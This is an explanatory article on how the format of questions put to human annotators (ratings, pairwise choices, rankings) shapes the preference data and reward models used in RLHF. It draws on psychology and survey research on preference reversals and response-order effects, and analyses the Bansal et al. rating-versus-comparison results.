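# How question format changes the human preference data used to train AI

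## How human judgments become a training reward

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learn to predict the next word across a very large body of text. This makes them fluent, but they can still misread what a user wants or state falsehoods. Later stages of training teach them which answers people prefer. For many requests, people's preferences are the only standard available, because no test can settle whether a poem is charming or an explanation clear. Developers therefore pay people to judge the models' answers, and they turn those judgments into a training signal. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

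Annotators, the people who judge a model's answers, may be asked to score one answer out of seven, pick the better of two, or rank four. Whether the question format changes what the model learns depends on how their judgments are converted into a training reward.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes one way to turn human judgments into a training reward, which OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors first wrote good answers to a set of prompts (the text a user types), and OpenAI trained its existing model, GPT-3, to imitate them. The model then produced several responses to the same prompt, and the contractors ranked them. OpenAI used the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, which gives a response to a prompt a single score, higher if the contractors would probably prefer it. Finally, the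 language model wrote new responses, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization) adjusted the language model to produce responses that scored higher, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point.

No human takes part in that last step. The contractors' rankings covered about 33,000 prompts, whereas the final training ran for 256,000 rounds of one response each, scored only by the reward model. If the way OpenAI asked the question had biased the rankings, and the reward model had learned that bias, it would have been present in all 256,000 rounds.

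A simpler way to use a reward model, called best-of-n, leaves the language model unchanged. The system generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) used this method to compare reward models trained on data from different question formats.

### One pair of responses in four formats

Suppose a user asks for the capital of France. *Lecture 8* of researcher Nathan Lambert's course on RLHF gives two responses that an annotator might have to choose between. Response A is "Paris", and Response B is "Paris – the capital since 987, home of the Eiffel Tower". Both are correct, but B tells the user more and A is quicker to read. To rank four responses, we add C, "a city on the Seine", which doesn't answer the question, and D, "Lyon", which is wrong. One annotator with a mild taste for detail might leave the following records.

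| Format | What the annotator enters | What training can use |
|---|---|---|
| Rating, 1 to 7 | A gets 5, B gets 6 | two numbers |
| Pairwise comparison | "B is better" | B over A |
| Comparison with strength | "B is slightly better" | B over A, with a strength of 1 on a scale of 3 |
| Ranking of four | B, A, C, D | six pairs: B over A, C and D; A over C and D; C over D |

A rating is a score for one response on a fixed scale. The annotator has to keep the standard in mind or take it from the guidelines, the written instructions that describe a good response. In a pairwise comparison, the other response serves as the standard. Many papers, including one by Bansal and his co-authors, call a pairwise comparison a "ranking", but here a ranking means an ordering of three or more responses.

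One project can use several formats on the same responses. OpenAI's contractors first saw each response by itself, rated it from 1 to 7 and answered yes/no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice. On a second page, they saw all the responses together and ranked them. The instructions encouraged ties between responses of similar quality, but OpenAI dropped tied pairs and trained the reward model only on the remaining rankings.

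For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, a dataset from the chip company NVIDIA, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) also had annotators rate responses before comparing them. Annotators scored each response from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. They then chose among six grades, from "Response 1 is much better" through "slightly better" on either side to "Response 2 is much better", or marked neither response as valid. A comparison with no way to call two responses equal is a forced choice. The team wanted to stop annotators from staying neutral and to make them look harder at small differences.

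Rankings are popular because they produce more data for little extra work. An annotator who rates four responses gives four data points, while one who ranks them gives six pairs, and ranking nine responses gives 36. These pairs are less informative than the same number of independent comparisons, since one person produced them all in one sitting from the same few texts. When OpenAI shuffled such pairs into its training data as if they were separate, the reward model overfitted, meaning it fitted its training examples closely but did worse on new ones. Processing all the pairs from one prompt together solved the problem.

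### Two training objectives

A reward model starts out with more or less arbitrary scores. Training changes its internal parameters step by step to reduce the loss, which measures how badly the scores fit the annotators' recorded judgments. Ratings and comparisons require different losses.

For ratings the usual choice is regression with a squared error. Write r(x, y) for the reward model's score for response y to prompt x, and s for the annotator's rating. The loss for one rating is

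(r(x, y) − s)²

and training makes the sum of these terms over all ratings as small as it can. If the annotator gave response B a 6 and the reward model gives it a 4, the loss is 4. At a score of 5.5 the loss is only 0.25. If three annotators give B a 5, a 6 and a 7, the score that minimises the total is their average, 6.

Comparisons contain no target number, so the reward model needs a rule that connects scores with choices. Nearly all of this work uses a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley-Terry model gives the probability that an annotator prefers A to B as

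P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

where r_A and r_B are the two scores and exp is the exponential function. With equal scores the probability is 50%. If A scores one point higher it is 73%, and with a gap of two points it is 88%. The loss for one comparison is −log P, where P is the probability that the formula gave to the choice the annotator actually made. Suppose the reward model scores A two points above B. If the annotator also chose A, the loss is 0.13 and training changes little. If she chose B, the loss is 2.13, and training pushes A's score down and B's up.

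The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding ten points to both changes nothing. Ratings can show whether both answers are excellent or both are terrible, but comparisons show only which one is better. OpenAI therefore had to set the zero point of its reward separately, by making the average score of the contractors' own written answers zero.

The size of the gap between two responses' scores depends on how consistently annotators choose the same one, not on how much they care. If 73 of 100 annotators pick B over A, the loss is smallest when B scores about one point higher. If 88 pick B, it is smallest when B scores about two points higher. A trivial flaw that every annotator notices can therefore open a wider gap than a serious one that half of them miss. The standard loss also has no term for anything except the two scores, such as which response came first on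 the screen, though a statistician can add one.

### The assumption of a single ordering

Regression and Bradley-Terry produce scores on different scales, but developers expect both to put responses in the same order. If people think response B is better than response A, B should get the higher score whether the reward model learned from ratings, choices, graded choices or rankings.

*RLHF Deciphered*, a critical review by Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), explains that RLHF treats every judgment as information about a hidden function, the "oracular reward", which gives each pair of prompt and response one true value. A rating gives that value directly, and a comparison shows which of two values is larger. Given enough feedback of either kind, the reward model should recover the same function, or at least the same ordering. This requires that the oracular reward exists and stays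 the same when the question format changes, though nobody has to observe it.

The assumption of a single ordering allows for some inconsistency. A five-point scale is coarse, so an annotator may give A and B a 4 each and still pick B when she has to choose. Random error is also compatible with the assumption, because the Bradley-Terry formula gives the lower-valued response some chance of being picked. A format effect is a problem, because the way of asking shifts judgments of the same responses in a consistent direction. Its clearest form is a strict reversal, where one format favours A and the other favours B. Bansal et al. found that human ratings and choices disagreed on 58% of comparisons, but that figure includes cases where only one of the two formats produced a tie, which are not reversals.

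The justification for fitting one number to a person's preferences goes back to a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1947. It shows that a single utility function can represent preferences that obey a few axioms. One axiom is transitivity, which means that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Lambert holds that RLHF meets essentially none of these conditions, partly because preferences depend on context and framing. That is a lecturer's blunt summary, and it doesn't measure how much the failures matter in practice. A reward model can still be useful if its ordering is slightly wrong.

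### Two kinds of agreement

Inter-annotator agreement is how often different annotators give the same judgment. If two people compare the same 100 pairs of responses and pick the same winner in 73, their agreement is 73%. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports 72.6% agreement among the contractors who produced its training data.

Test-retest agreement is how often an annotator gives the same judgment when shown the same item again. Suppose an annotator judges 100 pairs of responses, sees them again three weeks later with no reminder of her choices, and picks the same winner in 85. Her test-retest agreement is 85%, and her flip rate, the share of repeated comparisons in which she changes her choice, is 15%.

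Two annotators can each be perfectly consistent and still disagree on every pair like the one about Paris, if one always wants the short answer and the other always wants the long one. Inter-annotator agreement of 73% might therefore mean that people have different tastes or that each of them is partly guessing, and only repeated judgments from the same people can separate the two. The Bradley-Terry model can't, because it fits the same one-point gap whether 73 people out of 100 firmly prefer B or each of them would pick B 73 times out of 100. Chaudhari and colleagues note that a reward with one fixed value per response ignores both sources of variation, since it averages over annotators and assumes that a person always gives the same response the same score.

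Raw agreement percentages depend on how many options annotators have and on what counts as a match. Bansal and his co-authors report 62.7% agreement on comparisons, but that figure can't be compared directly with OpenAI's. Their annotators could answer "equal", and they measured agreement by checking a fourth annotator against the majority of three others, giving half a point when only one side said "equal".

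Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two annotators, corrected for chance. It is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by one minus the agreement expected by chance, so 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. Two annotators who agree on 73% of forced choices, where chance would give 50%, have a kappa of 0.46. On graded scales, researchers often use a weighted version, in which a disagreement counts more heavily the further apart the two grades are.

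Measured agreement between annotators depends on whether it is computed before or after the data is filtered. In the HelpSteer2 comparisons, the weighted kappa was 0.489 on the raw judgments. Wang and colleagues then kept the three most similar judgments for each pair and dropped pairs where even those three were far apart, which raised it to 0.843. Dropping pairs whose average judgment was zero raised it to 0.878. The filtering is a sensible way to get clean training data, but it raises agreement by construction, and 0.878 describes only the judgments that remained. The raw figure of 0.489 is the better guide to how far people agree when asked to grade a preference.

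### What developers report using now

By 2026, developers use both human judgments and automatic checks in the last stages of training. When a program can verify a mathematical answer or run the code, they reward the model for being right without asking a person. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes training on both kinds of reward at once, with each response going either to a verifier or to a reward model. NVIDIA then trained a separate "alignment teacher", mainly with RLHF and partly on newly collected preference data. Nemotron 3.5 Super learned from this teacher and from teachers for other skills. The alignment teacher handled 20% of the prompts in the first phase of this learning and 30% in the second.

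Lambert reports that almost everyone trains on pairwise comparisons, reduced to a chosen and a rejected response, and keeps ratings as supplementary data. The questions annotators answer to produce those comparisons vary. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), the successor to the NVIDIA dataset above, kept its six grades of preference and no tie option, and collected over 40,000 samples with three to five annotators on each. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) used a simple forced choice between two long reports and required its 16 annotators to read both in full before comparing them. For *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), on a model that handles images as well as text, annotators compared several responses at once on a five-point scale and also picked the one that would need the least editing. In *PrivacyAlign*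 (2026), annotators chose between two responses and marked separately whether each one leaked sensitive information or left out something the task needed.

Some newer reward models mix the formats. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) uses a generative reward model, a language model that writes out its assessment instead of just returning a number. Training rewards this model for matching both the helpfulness scores of two responses and their order. The training data combine HelpSteer3 with votes from Arena, a public website where visitors compare two models' answers and may call a tie. Training one model on both ratings and comparisons, with ties allowed in only one source, is easiest to justify if they all measure the same thing. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) adopted the same mixture for its RLHF.

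Developers often reuse existing reward models, which carries old design choices into new models. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly published training recipe, used a reward model from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) instead of collecting new human labels for its reward. That model's 26 million training pairs came from a mixture of human checking and LLM judges, which are language models that stand in for annotators. In this case, human preferences guided the judges.

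The companies with the most widely used models publish less. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, as reproduced by ConductAtlas, a site that compares companies' published policies, lists "preference selection" among the tasks of workers Anthropic engages through data platforms. Wang, Zeng and colleagues observed in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to annotate data, although they had the strongest language models to do it with. Lambert writes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his book on RLHF, that it is unknown how much of the preference data behind the latest models comes from people and how much from other models. He adds that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

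## What psychology and survey research found about question format

If all of a person's judgments come from one underlying ordering, they should name a higher price for the gamble they would choose over another, and rate it as more attractive. From the late 1960s, psychologists looked for cases where this fails, and survey researchers encountered similar problems when they repeated or rearranged questions in opinion polls.

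### Choosing a bet and pricing it

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) showed 173 male students 12 pairs of imaginary bets and asked which bet in each pair they would rather play. Each pair had a safe bet with a small prize and a risky bet with a large one, and the two were worth about the same on average. In one pair, the safe bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, worth $3.95 on average. The risky bet gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2, worth $3.94. After about an hour of other work, the students saw each bet by itself and named the lowest price at which they would sell the right to play it.

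The students chose the safe bet about half the time but usually put the higher price on the risky one. Of the 173 students, 127 reversed their preference this way in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. The opposite reversal, choosing the risky bet but pricing the safe one higher, was rare, and 83% of the students never made it.

Careless mistakes could cause some reversals, so Lichtenstein and Slovic modelled the answers that mistakes alone would produce. They assumed that a student truly prefers the safe bet with probability p, however the question is put, and sometimes reports the opposite, with one error rate for choosing and another for pricing. The frequencies of the four possible combinations of answers (safe or risky chosen, safe or risky priced higher) are enough to solve for p and the two error rates. Solving for them gave p(1 − p) values of 0.295, 0.315 and 0.270 in the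 three experiments, which are impossible because p(1 − p) is at most 0.25, when p is one half. At one half, the two kinds of reversal should be equally common whatever the error rates are. But in the first experiment, 42.5% of all answers were reversals towards the risky bet and 3.1% were towards the safe one.

The students also reported clear preferences. After each choice, they rated how strongly they preferred the bet they had chosen, from 1 for slight to 4 for very strong. When they had chosen the safe bet, the average rating was 3.10 if they later priced the risky one higher and 3.06 if they didn't.

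A second experiment, with 49 pairs and buying prices instead of selling prices, produced fewer reversals but showed where they came from. The possible losses affected which bet students chose but not which one they priced higher. Students chose the safe bet 73% of the time when the risky bet carried the larger loss, compared with 34% when the risky bet carried the smaller loss. The more the risky bet's prize exceeded the safe bet's, the more students priced the risky bet higher (a correlation of 0.55), but this gap was unrelated to their choices (−0.03).

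Lichtenstein and Slovic argued that because a price is an amount of money, people start from the amount they could win and adjust it down too little for the odds and the possible loss. In the first experiment, the students' selling prices averaged $3.56 above expected value for the risky bets and 7 cents below it for the safe bets. People choosing between two bets have no such starting point. Slovic and two colleagues later generalised the idea as scale compatibility, which means that a feature counts for more when the answer must be given in the same units.

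This account applies only loosely to annotators, who give scores rather than prices. In the pair's earlier work, ratings of how attractive a bet was depended mostly on the probabilities, as choices did, and only prices depended mostly on the payoffs. So the gambling experiments show that changing the answer scale can change which features matter, but they don't by themselves imply that a 1-to-7 rating and a pairwise comparison will disagree.

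The tasks also differed in that students chose between two bets but priced them one at a time. One student explained that his view of a bet changed when he saw it alone "because it wasn't being compared with something". Schmeltzer, Caverni and Warglien tested this difference directly in *How does preference reversal appear and disappear?* and found that people who evaluated gambles separately favoured the riskier ones both when choosing and when pricing. The difference between judging options together and judging them separately is closer to what happens in annotation.

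### Judging options together or one at a time

In *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, Hsee (1996) kept the answer scale the same and changed only whether people saw the options together. In one study, 116 students said how much they would pay for a second-hand music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both offered more for the larger one. Students who saw only one offered somewhat more if it was the smaller, newer-looking one. This last difference was weak by itself (p = 0.1), but the shift between seeing both and seeing one was large and highly significant.

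The explanation is that some qualities are harder to judge alone than others. Anyone can see that a torn cover is bad, but few students know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary until they see one with 20,000. Showing options side by side instead of one at a time therefore shifts weight from easy-to-judge qualities to hard-to-judge ones.

Hsee tested this by changing how easy a quality was to judge. Students priced two CD players, one with better sound and one that held more discs. Sound quality was given as a distortion figure, which most of them could not interpret. Other students also learned the range of distortion figures on the market. The table gives the average prices, and the average salaries from a study in which students set pay for a programmer who had either more experience in an invented computer language or better university grades (out of 5). The dollar figures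 come from a later review, *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999).

| Option | Seen together | Seen alone |
|---|---|---|
| Programmer: 70 programs written, grade average 3.0 | $33,200 | $26,800 |
| Programmer: 10 programs written, grade average 4.9 | $31,200 | $32,700 |
| CD player with better sound, no range given | $228 | $212 |
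| CD player that holds more discs, no range given | $204 | $256 |
| CD player with better sound, range given | $222 | $222 |
| CD player that holds more discs, range given | $186 | $177 |

Once students knew the range, the reversal disappeared. In another experiment, extra information created a reversal. Students priced one or both of two televisions, each with index numbers for picture clarity and warranty. When neither number meant anything to them, they offered more for the clearer picture whether they saw one television or both. When they learned that the warranty number was its length in months, but the clarity number was still unexplained, those who saw only one television offered more for the one with the longer warranty, while those who saw both still offered more for the one with the clearer picture.

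A 1992 study by Bazerman, Loewenstein and White, described by Hsee and colleagues, is even closer to the contrast between ratings and comparisons. Participants imagined settling a dispute with a neighbour, either by receiving $600 while the neighbour got $800, or by receiving $500 each. When they compared the two settlements, 75% found the unequal one more acceptable. When they rated each settlement by itself, 71% rated the equal one higher. People can see that a settlement is unequal without comparing it to another, but they need the comparison to see that $500 is the smaller amount.

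People can even put a lower value on something that contains more of what they want. Hsee (1998) found that when people saw only one set of dinnerware at a time, they judged a set of 24 intact pieces more favourably than a set with the same 24, seven more intact pieces and a few broken ones. When they saw both sets together, they judged the larger one more favourably.

Rating scales can also fail to show real differences. Hsee and colleagues asked 294 students to rate an applicant's potential from 0 to 10 based on an unfamiliar exam score, which was 1,100, 1,200, 1,300 or 1,400. Among students with no information about the exam, the average rating rose from 5.13 for the lowest score to 5.84 for the highest. Among students who knew that the worst possible score was 1,100 and the best 1,400, it rose from 3.04 to 8.30. Raters without a standard tend to stay near the middle of the scale, even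 if what they are judging is excellent or terrible.

### Anchors and the order of options

In 1974 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the same incomplete adjustment as a general habit of judgment, which they called anchoring. They spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants and asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than the number it landed on. Participants then gave their own estimate. The median estimate was 25% for those who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% for those who saw it stop at 65. Rewards for accuracy didn't reduce the effect.

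The wheel was obviously irrelevant, but it still changed people's estimates. In other tasks, people supply the starting point themselves. Students who had five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave a median answer of 2,250. The median was 512 for students who saw the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. Both groups appear to have multiplied the first few numbers and adjusted upwards from there.

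The order of a survey's options also affects answers. *An Evaluation of a Cognitive Theory of Response-Order Effects in Survey Measurement* (Krosnick and Alwin, 1987) reports an experiment in the 1984 General Social Survey, a national survey of American adults. Interviewers showed each person a card listing 13 qualities a child might have and asked for the three most desirable. About a third of the sample saw the list in reverse order. "Has good manners" was among the top three for 26.4% of respondents when it came first and for 10.1% when it came last. Honesty fell from 65.7% when listed third to 48.4% when listed eleventh. It was the most popular choice in both versions, but good manners dropped from fifth to eleventh in popularity.

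Krosnick and Alwin explain this with what the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing, which means that people often look for an answer that is good enough instead of the best one. Someone reading down a card may accept the first few suitable items, and by the time she reaches the later ones, she is already thinking of reasons to choose the earlier ones. The effect was stronger among respondents with less schooling and lower vocabulary scores, as the explanation implies. The groups weren't assigned purely at random, since people who saw the standard order were better educated. That should have made the measured effect smaller, because better-educated people are less prone to it.

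When an interviewer reads the options aloud, the last one has an advantage because respondents can think about it without being interrupted by another option. *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally* (Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues, 2007) analysed 548 experiments from Gallup telephone polls. Each question had two options, and about half of the respondents heard them in reverse order. On average, an option gained 2.19 percentage points from being read last. The last option had a statistically significant advantage in 19.2% of the experiments and a significant disadvantage in 1.8%. The effect was larger for harder questions.

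These polls asked ordinary questions about politics and current events, so 2 points is a better guide to a typical two-option question than the 16 or 17 points found in the study of children's qualities. The rule that people favour the first option when they read a question and the last when they hear it is also less certain. In *A Cognitive Model of Response-Order Effects in Survey Measurement*, Schwarz, Hippler and Noelle-Neumann (1992) wrote that the conditions for either effect were poorly specified and that many of the findings seemed inconsistent.

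### Answers from people without an opinion

The experiments so far assume that people have some view that a question can distort. The political scientist Philip Converse doubted that many people do. *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (Converse, 1964) used interviews in which the same Americans answered the same policy questions up to three times over four years. On a typical question, only about 13 out of 20 people took the same side from one interview to the next, compared with the 10 expected by chance.

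Answers from the second interview predicted answers in the third no better than answers from the first did. If people had gradually changed their minds, the second interview would have been the better predictor. Converse concluded that the only plausible model that fitted this pattern was one in which some people hold a fixed opinion and everyone else answers at random every time. He called it the "black and white" model.

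The model can be used to estimate how many people are guessing. Guessers give the same answer twice about half the time, so if 30% of people have fixed views and 70% guess, 65% (30 + 35) will give matching answers. A guesser also has a one-in-four chance of giving the same answer in all three interviews, so 17.5% of the sample would look perfectly consistent by luck, compared with the 30% who really were. Repeating a question once or twice can therefore show roughly how many people hold an opinion, but not which people do.

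Converse's model, which divided people into those with real opinions and those who answered at random, fit almost perfectly on a question about whether housing and electricity should be left to private business. He put fewer than 20% of the electorate in the group with real opinions on that question. The model fit other questions less well, which he attributed to a small number of people who had really changed their minds. Answers about school desegregation and job guarantees were more stable than answers about foreign aid, and party loyalty was more stable than any of them.

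The main objection, made by the political scientist Christopher Achen in 1975, is that vague questions can produce the same data. If everyone has a fixed view but each answer adds some random error, answers four years apart will agree as often as answers two years apart. Converse had anticipated this objection and looked for people who had raised an issue unprompted elsewhere in their interviews. Their answers on that issue were much more stable, nearly as stable as party loyalty. The same wording worked well for people who cared about the subject, so bad wording can't be the whole explanation. But it may still have added error to everyone else's answers, in which case some of the people Converse counted as guessers had weak opinions that a clearer question would have picked up.

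### Constructed and discovered preferences

In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), Slovic reviewed the gambling research and related findings. He argued that people often don't have a complete set of preferences to report, so they form an answer when asked, based on whatever the question brings to mind. Pricing a bet draws attention to the prize, while comparing two bets draws attention to the chance of losing, so neither answer is a distorted version of a truer preference. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), Wu applies the same argument to people who judge AI responses.

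A constructed preference is different from having no opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that someone who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, and training on it can be reasonable. Training on the answers is a problem when they vary with something the reward model shouldn't learn, such as surface wording or presentation order, or when the person had no preference at all.

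The economist Charles Plott defended a rival position, the discovered preference hypothesis, in 1996. He argued that people have stable preferences but need practice, feedback and a reason to care before they can act on them. On this view, when students face an unfamiliar task for imaginary money, their answers mostly reflect confusion, and the inconsistencies should shrink as people learn.

Incentives alone don't eliminate preference reversals. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's third experiment, 14 students played for real money after long individual instruction. They made every choice and named every price three times, with a reminder of their earlier answers before the last round. Six still put a higher price on the other bet every time they had chosen the safe one, and five did so sometimes. Lichtenstein and Slovic's *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* found the same pattern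 among patrons of a Las Vegas casino playing with their own money. In 1979, David Grether and Charles Plott tried to get rid of the effect by tightening the economic controls, but the reversals remained.

Practice with feedback did more to make people's answers consistent. James Cox and Grether reported in 1996 that when people priced bets in repeated auctions, their prices came to match their choices after about five rounds. The study of CD players also fits Plott's view, since people who knew what the distortion figures meant gave consistent answers.

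The interviews after the third gambling experiment are harder to interpret. The experimenters showed 11 students their inconsistencies and pressed them to change. Six gave way quickly. Three gave way only after a demonstration of how their answers could cost them money. The experimenter would sell a student the risky bet at his own price, swap it for the safe bet he said he preferred, buy that back at the lower price he had put on it, and start again. Two refused to change anything and insisted that both answers reflected their feelings. Nine of the 11 ended up with consistent answers, which would support Plott if those answers were what the students had wanted all along. The interviews don't show that, because the students changed under increasing pressure from the experimenter.

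If Plott is right, rating and comparison should give increasingly similar results as annotators gain experience, and a developer training a reward model can treat the remaining gap as error. If Slovic is right, the choice of question format partly determines which preferences the model learns. Annotation also lacks the feedback that helped in the auctions. People can see whether a bet pays out, but an annotator who picks the duller of two poems never finds out that she would have enjoyed the other one more. A supervisor can teach her how to apply the guidelines, but then two formats may come to agree because annotators have learned the same rule, whatever they would have preferred without it.

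### What this predicts for annotators

Annotators probably weigh qualities differently in ratings and comparisons. A spelling mistake or a rude opening is easy to notice in a single response, so it should count for more in ratings. Depth and completeness are harder to judge without another response to compare, so they should count for more in comparisons. Someone who sees only the answer "Paris" may not notice what it leaves out until they see it next to a longer answer. The difference between formats should be smaller for annotators who already know what a good answer contains. It may grow if the guidelines explain one quality in detail and leave another vague, as happened with the televisions.

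When annotators judge the same pair twice in the same format, they should change their answers most often on close calls. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a small difference in score means the probability of preferring either response is near 50%. Satisficing should have a similar effect, because an annotator who finds both responses acceptable has little reason to look beyond the first. Reversals between formats may not follow this pattern. The students who chose one bet but put a higher price on the other were just as confident in their choices as those who didn't.

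Judgments that depend on values should be least stable when the annotator has never thought about the issue. Asking her whether an answer about a distant political dispute is balanced is more like Converse's questions about foreign aid than his question about party loyalty. If her judgment changes a month later, she may have had no view, or the guidelines may not have defined "balanced", and researchers can't tell which from the change alone.

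It isn't clear how much of this applies to pairs of texts. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that comparing two concrete responses is sometimes more direct than answering a question about abstract preferences. An annotator can reread both responses and reject one that names the wrong capital for a country without relying on opinion. Researchers also designed the gambling pairs to produce reversals, giving both bets the same expected value but one better odds and the other a larger prize. In many pairs of responses, one is better in most respects, so we can't assume that a reversal rate like 73% applies to them.

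Annotation can also blur the difference between judging alone and judging side by side. Hsee's participants in the separate condition saw only one option, whereas OpenAI's contractors rated several responses to the same prompt in a row. Hsee and colleagues note that people who see options in sequence may compare them with earlier ones, which makes their judgments partly joint. That should reduce the gap between the two formats. But people judging bets or dictionaries were given the relevant features, whereas an annotator has to find an error in a response before it can affect her judgment, and she may notice it only when a second response contradicts the first.

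## Ratings against comparisons on the same responses

Testing these predictions requires annotators to judge the same responses in both formats. Bansal and colleagues collected such judgments from crowdworkers and concluded that ratings and comparisons disagree about 60% of the time. A year later, in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between the two. Much of the difference between these results comes from who the annotators were and how the researchers counted ties.

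### The 60% figure

Bansal and colleagues used 500 pairs of responses. The small language model Alpaca-7B wrote both responses in each pair to the same instruction. The researchers recruited workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for short paid tasks, and paid them $18 an hour. Four workers rated each of the 1,000 responses from 1 to 7 without seeing the other response in the pair. Four workers also compared each pair, choosing response 1, response 2 or "equal". All workers were told to consider accuracy, coherence and harmlessness and to add their own judgment.

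The team combined the answers of three of the four workers to get one verdict per pair from each format. For comparisons, they took the majority vote, or one of the three answers at random if all three differed. For ratings, they averaged the three scores for each response and counted the higher-scoring response as preferred. The table compares the verdicts from the two formats, as percentages of all pairs.

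| | Comparison: equal | Comparison: response 1 | Comparison: response 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings: equal | 13.3 | 12.4 | 15.1 | 40.8 |
| Ratings: response 1 higher | 8.2 | 13.1 | 7.8 | 29.1 |
| Ratings: response 2 higher | 9.3 | 6.4 | 14.2 | 30.0 |
| Total | 30.9 | 32.0 | 37.1 | 100 |

The formats gave the same verdict on 13.3 + 13.1 + 14.2 = 40.6% of pairs, so they disagreed on 59.4%. The paper's text gives 58% for people and 59.4% for GPT-3.5, a language model that took the same test, but its tables have the two figures the other way round. (LLM judges in general are widely inconsistent between scoring and comparing, according to *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025).)

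Most of the 59.4% are pairs that tied in one format but not the other. The next table separates these from strict reversals, where the two formats gave opposite winners. Its last column gives the shares we would expect if the two formats had the same totals as above but were independent.

| Outcome | Observed | Expected if the formats were unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict in both formats | 40.6% | 33.1% |
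| Tie in one format only | 45.0% | 46.5% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 20.4% |

Ratings and comparisons agree slightly more than expected by chance (Cohen's kappa of 0.11). But they favor opposite responses in only 14.2% of pairs, about a quarter of the disagreement.

The 14.2% figure understates how often reversals happen, because a reversal is only possible when both formats produce a winner. Both did on 41.5% of pairs, about 207 of the 500, and they picked opposite winners on 34% of those. Random picks would disagree 50% of the time. With a sample this small, the true share could easily be 28% or 40%. The 34% figure is the experiment's most informative measure of whether ratings and comparisons favour different responses, and it is far from both 60% and zero.

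Developers usually drop ties, or comparisons with no winner, from reward model training, as OpenAI did. Here they would lose 31% of the pairs if they collected comparisons, and 41% if they collected ratings and converted them into comparisons. Only 13.3% of the pairs were tied in both formats, close to the 12.6% expected by chance. If ties marked the pairs that really are equally good, the overlap should be much larger.

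### Where the ties come from

The interface discouraged ties only in the comparison task, where the tie button included the words "Use Sparingly". In the rating task, workers saw each response alone, so they couldn't have known when they were giving two responses the same number. Workers were also generous, scoring about 80% of the responses above 4 out of 7 and giving many a 7, which leaves little room to separate two good responses.

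Rounding probably increased the number of ties. When Bansal and colleagues measured agreement between raters, they rounded the average of three scores to the nearest whole number, and the 40.8% of ties suggests that they did the same here. If one response scores 5, 5 and 4 and the other scores 5, 5 and 6, their averages are 4.67 and 5.33. Both round to 5, so the pair counts as a tie despite a gap of two thirds of a point. Averages of 5.33 and 5.67 are only a third of a point apart, but they round to 5 and 6, so that pair counts as a preference.

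Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, treat a rating as the annotator's private estimate of a text's worth, rounded up to the next whole number. If she values two texts at 2.1 and 2.9, both get a 3, and her preference for the second becomes a tie. But if she has one stable ordering and applies it without error, rounding never gives the worse text a higher rating. Coarse scales can therefore explain many of the one-sided ties, but a strict reversal must have another cause, such as random error, a different annotator or a change in what she values.

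Averaging ratings over many texts, however, can reverse which of two systems ranks higher, as Ethayarajh and Jurafsky prove. Suppose every story by system X is worth 2.9, while half of Y's stories are worth 2.1 and half 3.1. X is better on average, by 2.9 to 2.6. If raters round up to whole numbers, X's stories all get a 3 and Y's get equal numbers of 3s and 4s, so Y wins by 3.5 to 3. This can only happen when the two systems' true averages are within a point of each other, which is common when a new model is a small improvement on an old one.

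They also asked annotators to judge stories by versions of GPT-3 of different sizes, once with five-point ratings and once by estimating how likely they were to prefer one system's stories to another's after reading some of each. Based on earlier work, they expected five differences, mostly that a larger model would beat the next smaller one. The estimates showed all five, but the ratings showed only two. Annotators also rated stories written by people significantly lower than the largest model's. If the expected order was right, this is evidence that ratings can hide real differences. It is weaker evidence about comparisons of single responses, because the annotators were judging whole systems.

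### Different people gave the ratings and the comparisons

In the Bansal experiment, 13 workers gave all the ratings and another 13 gave all the comparisons. Any difference between the ratings and the comparisons could therefore come from the question format or from the people answering, and the design can't separate those causes. Two people with different tastes would produce reversals even if each would prefer the same response in both formats.

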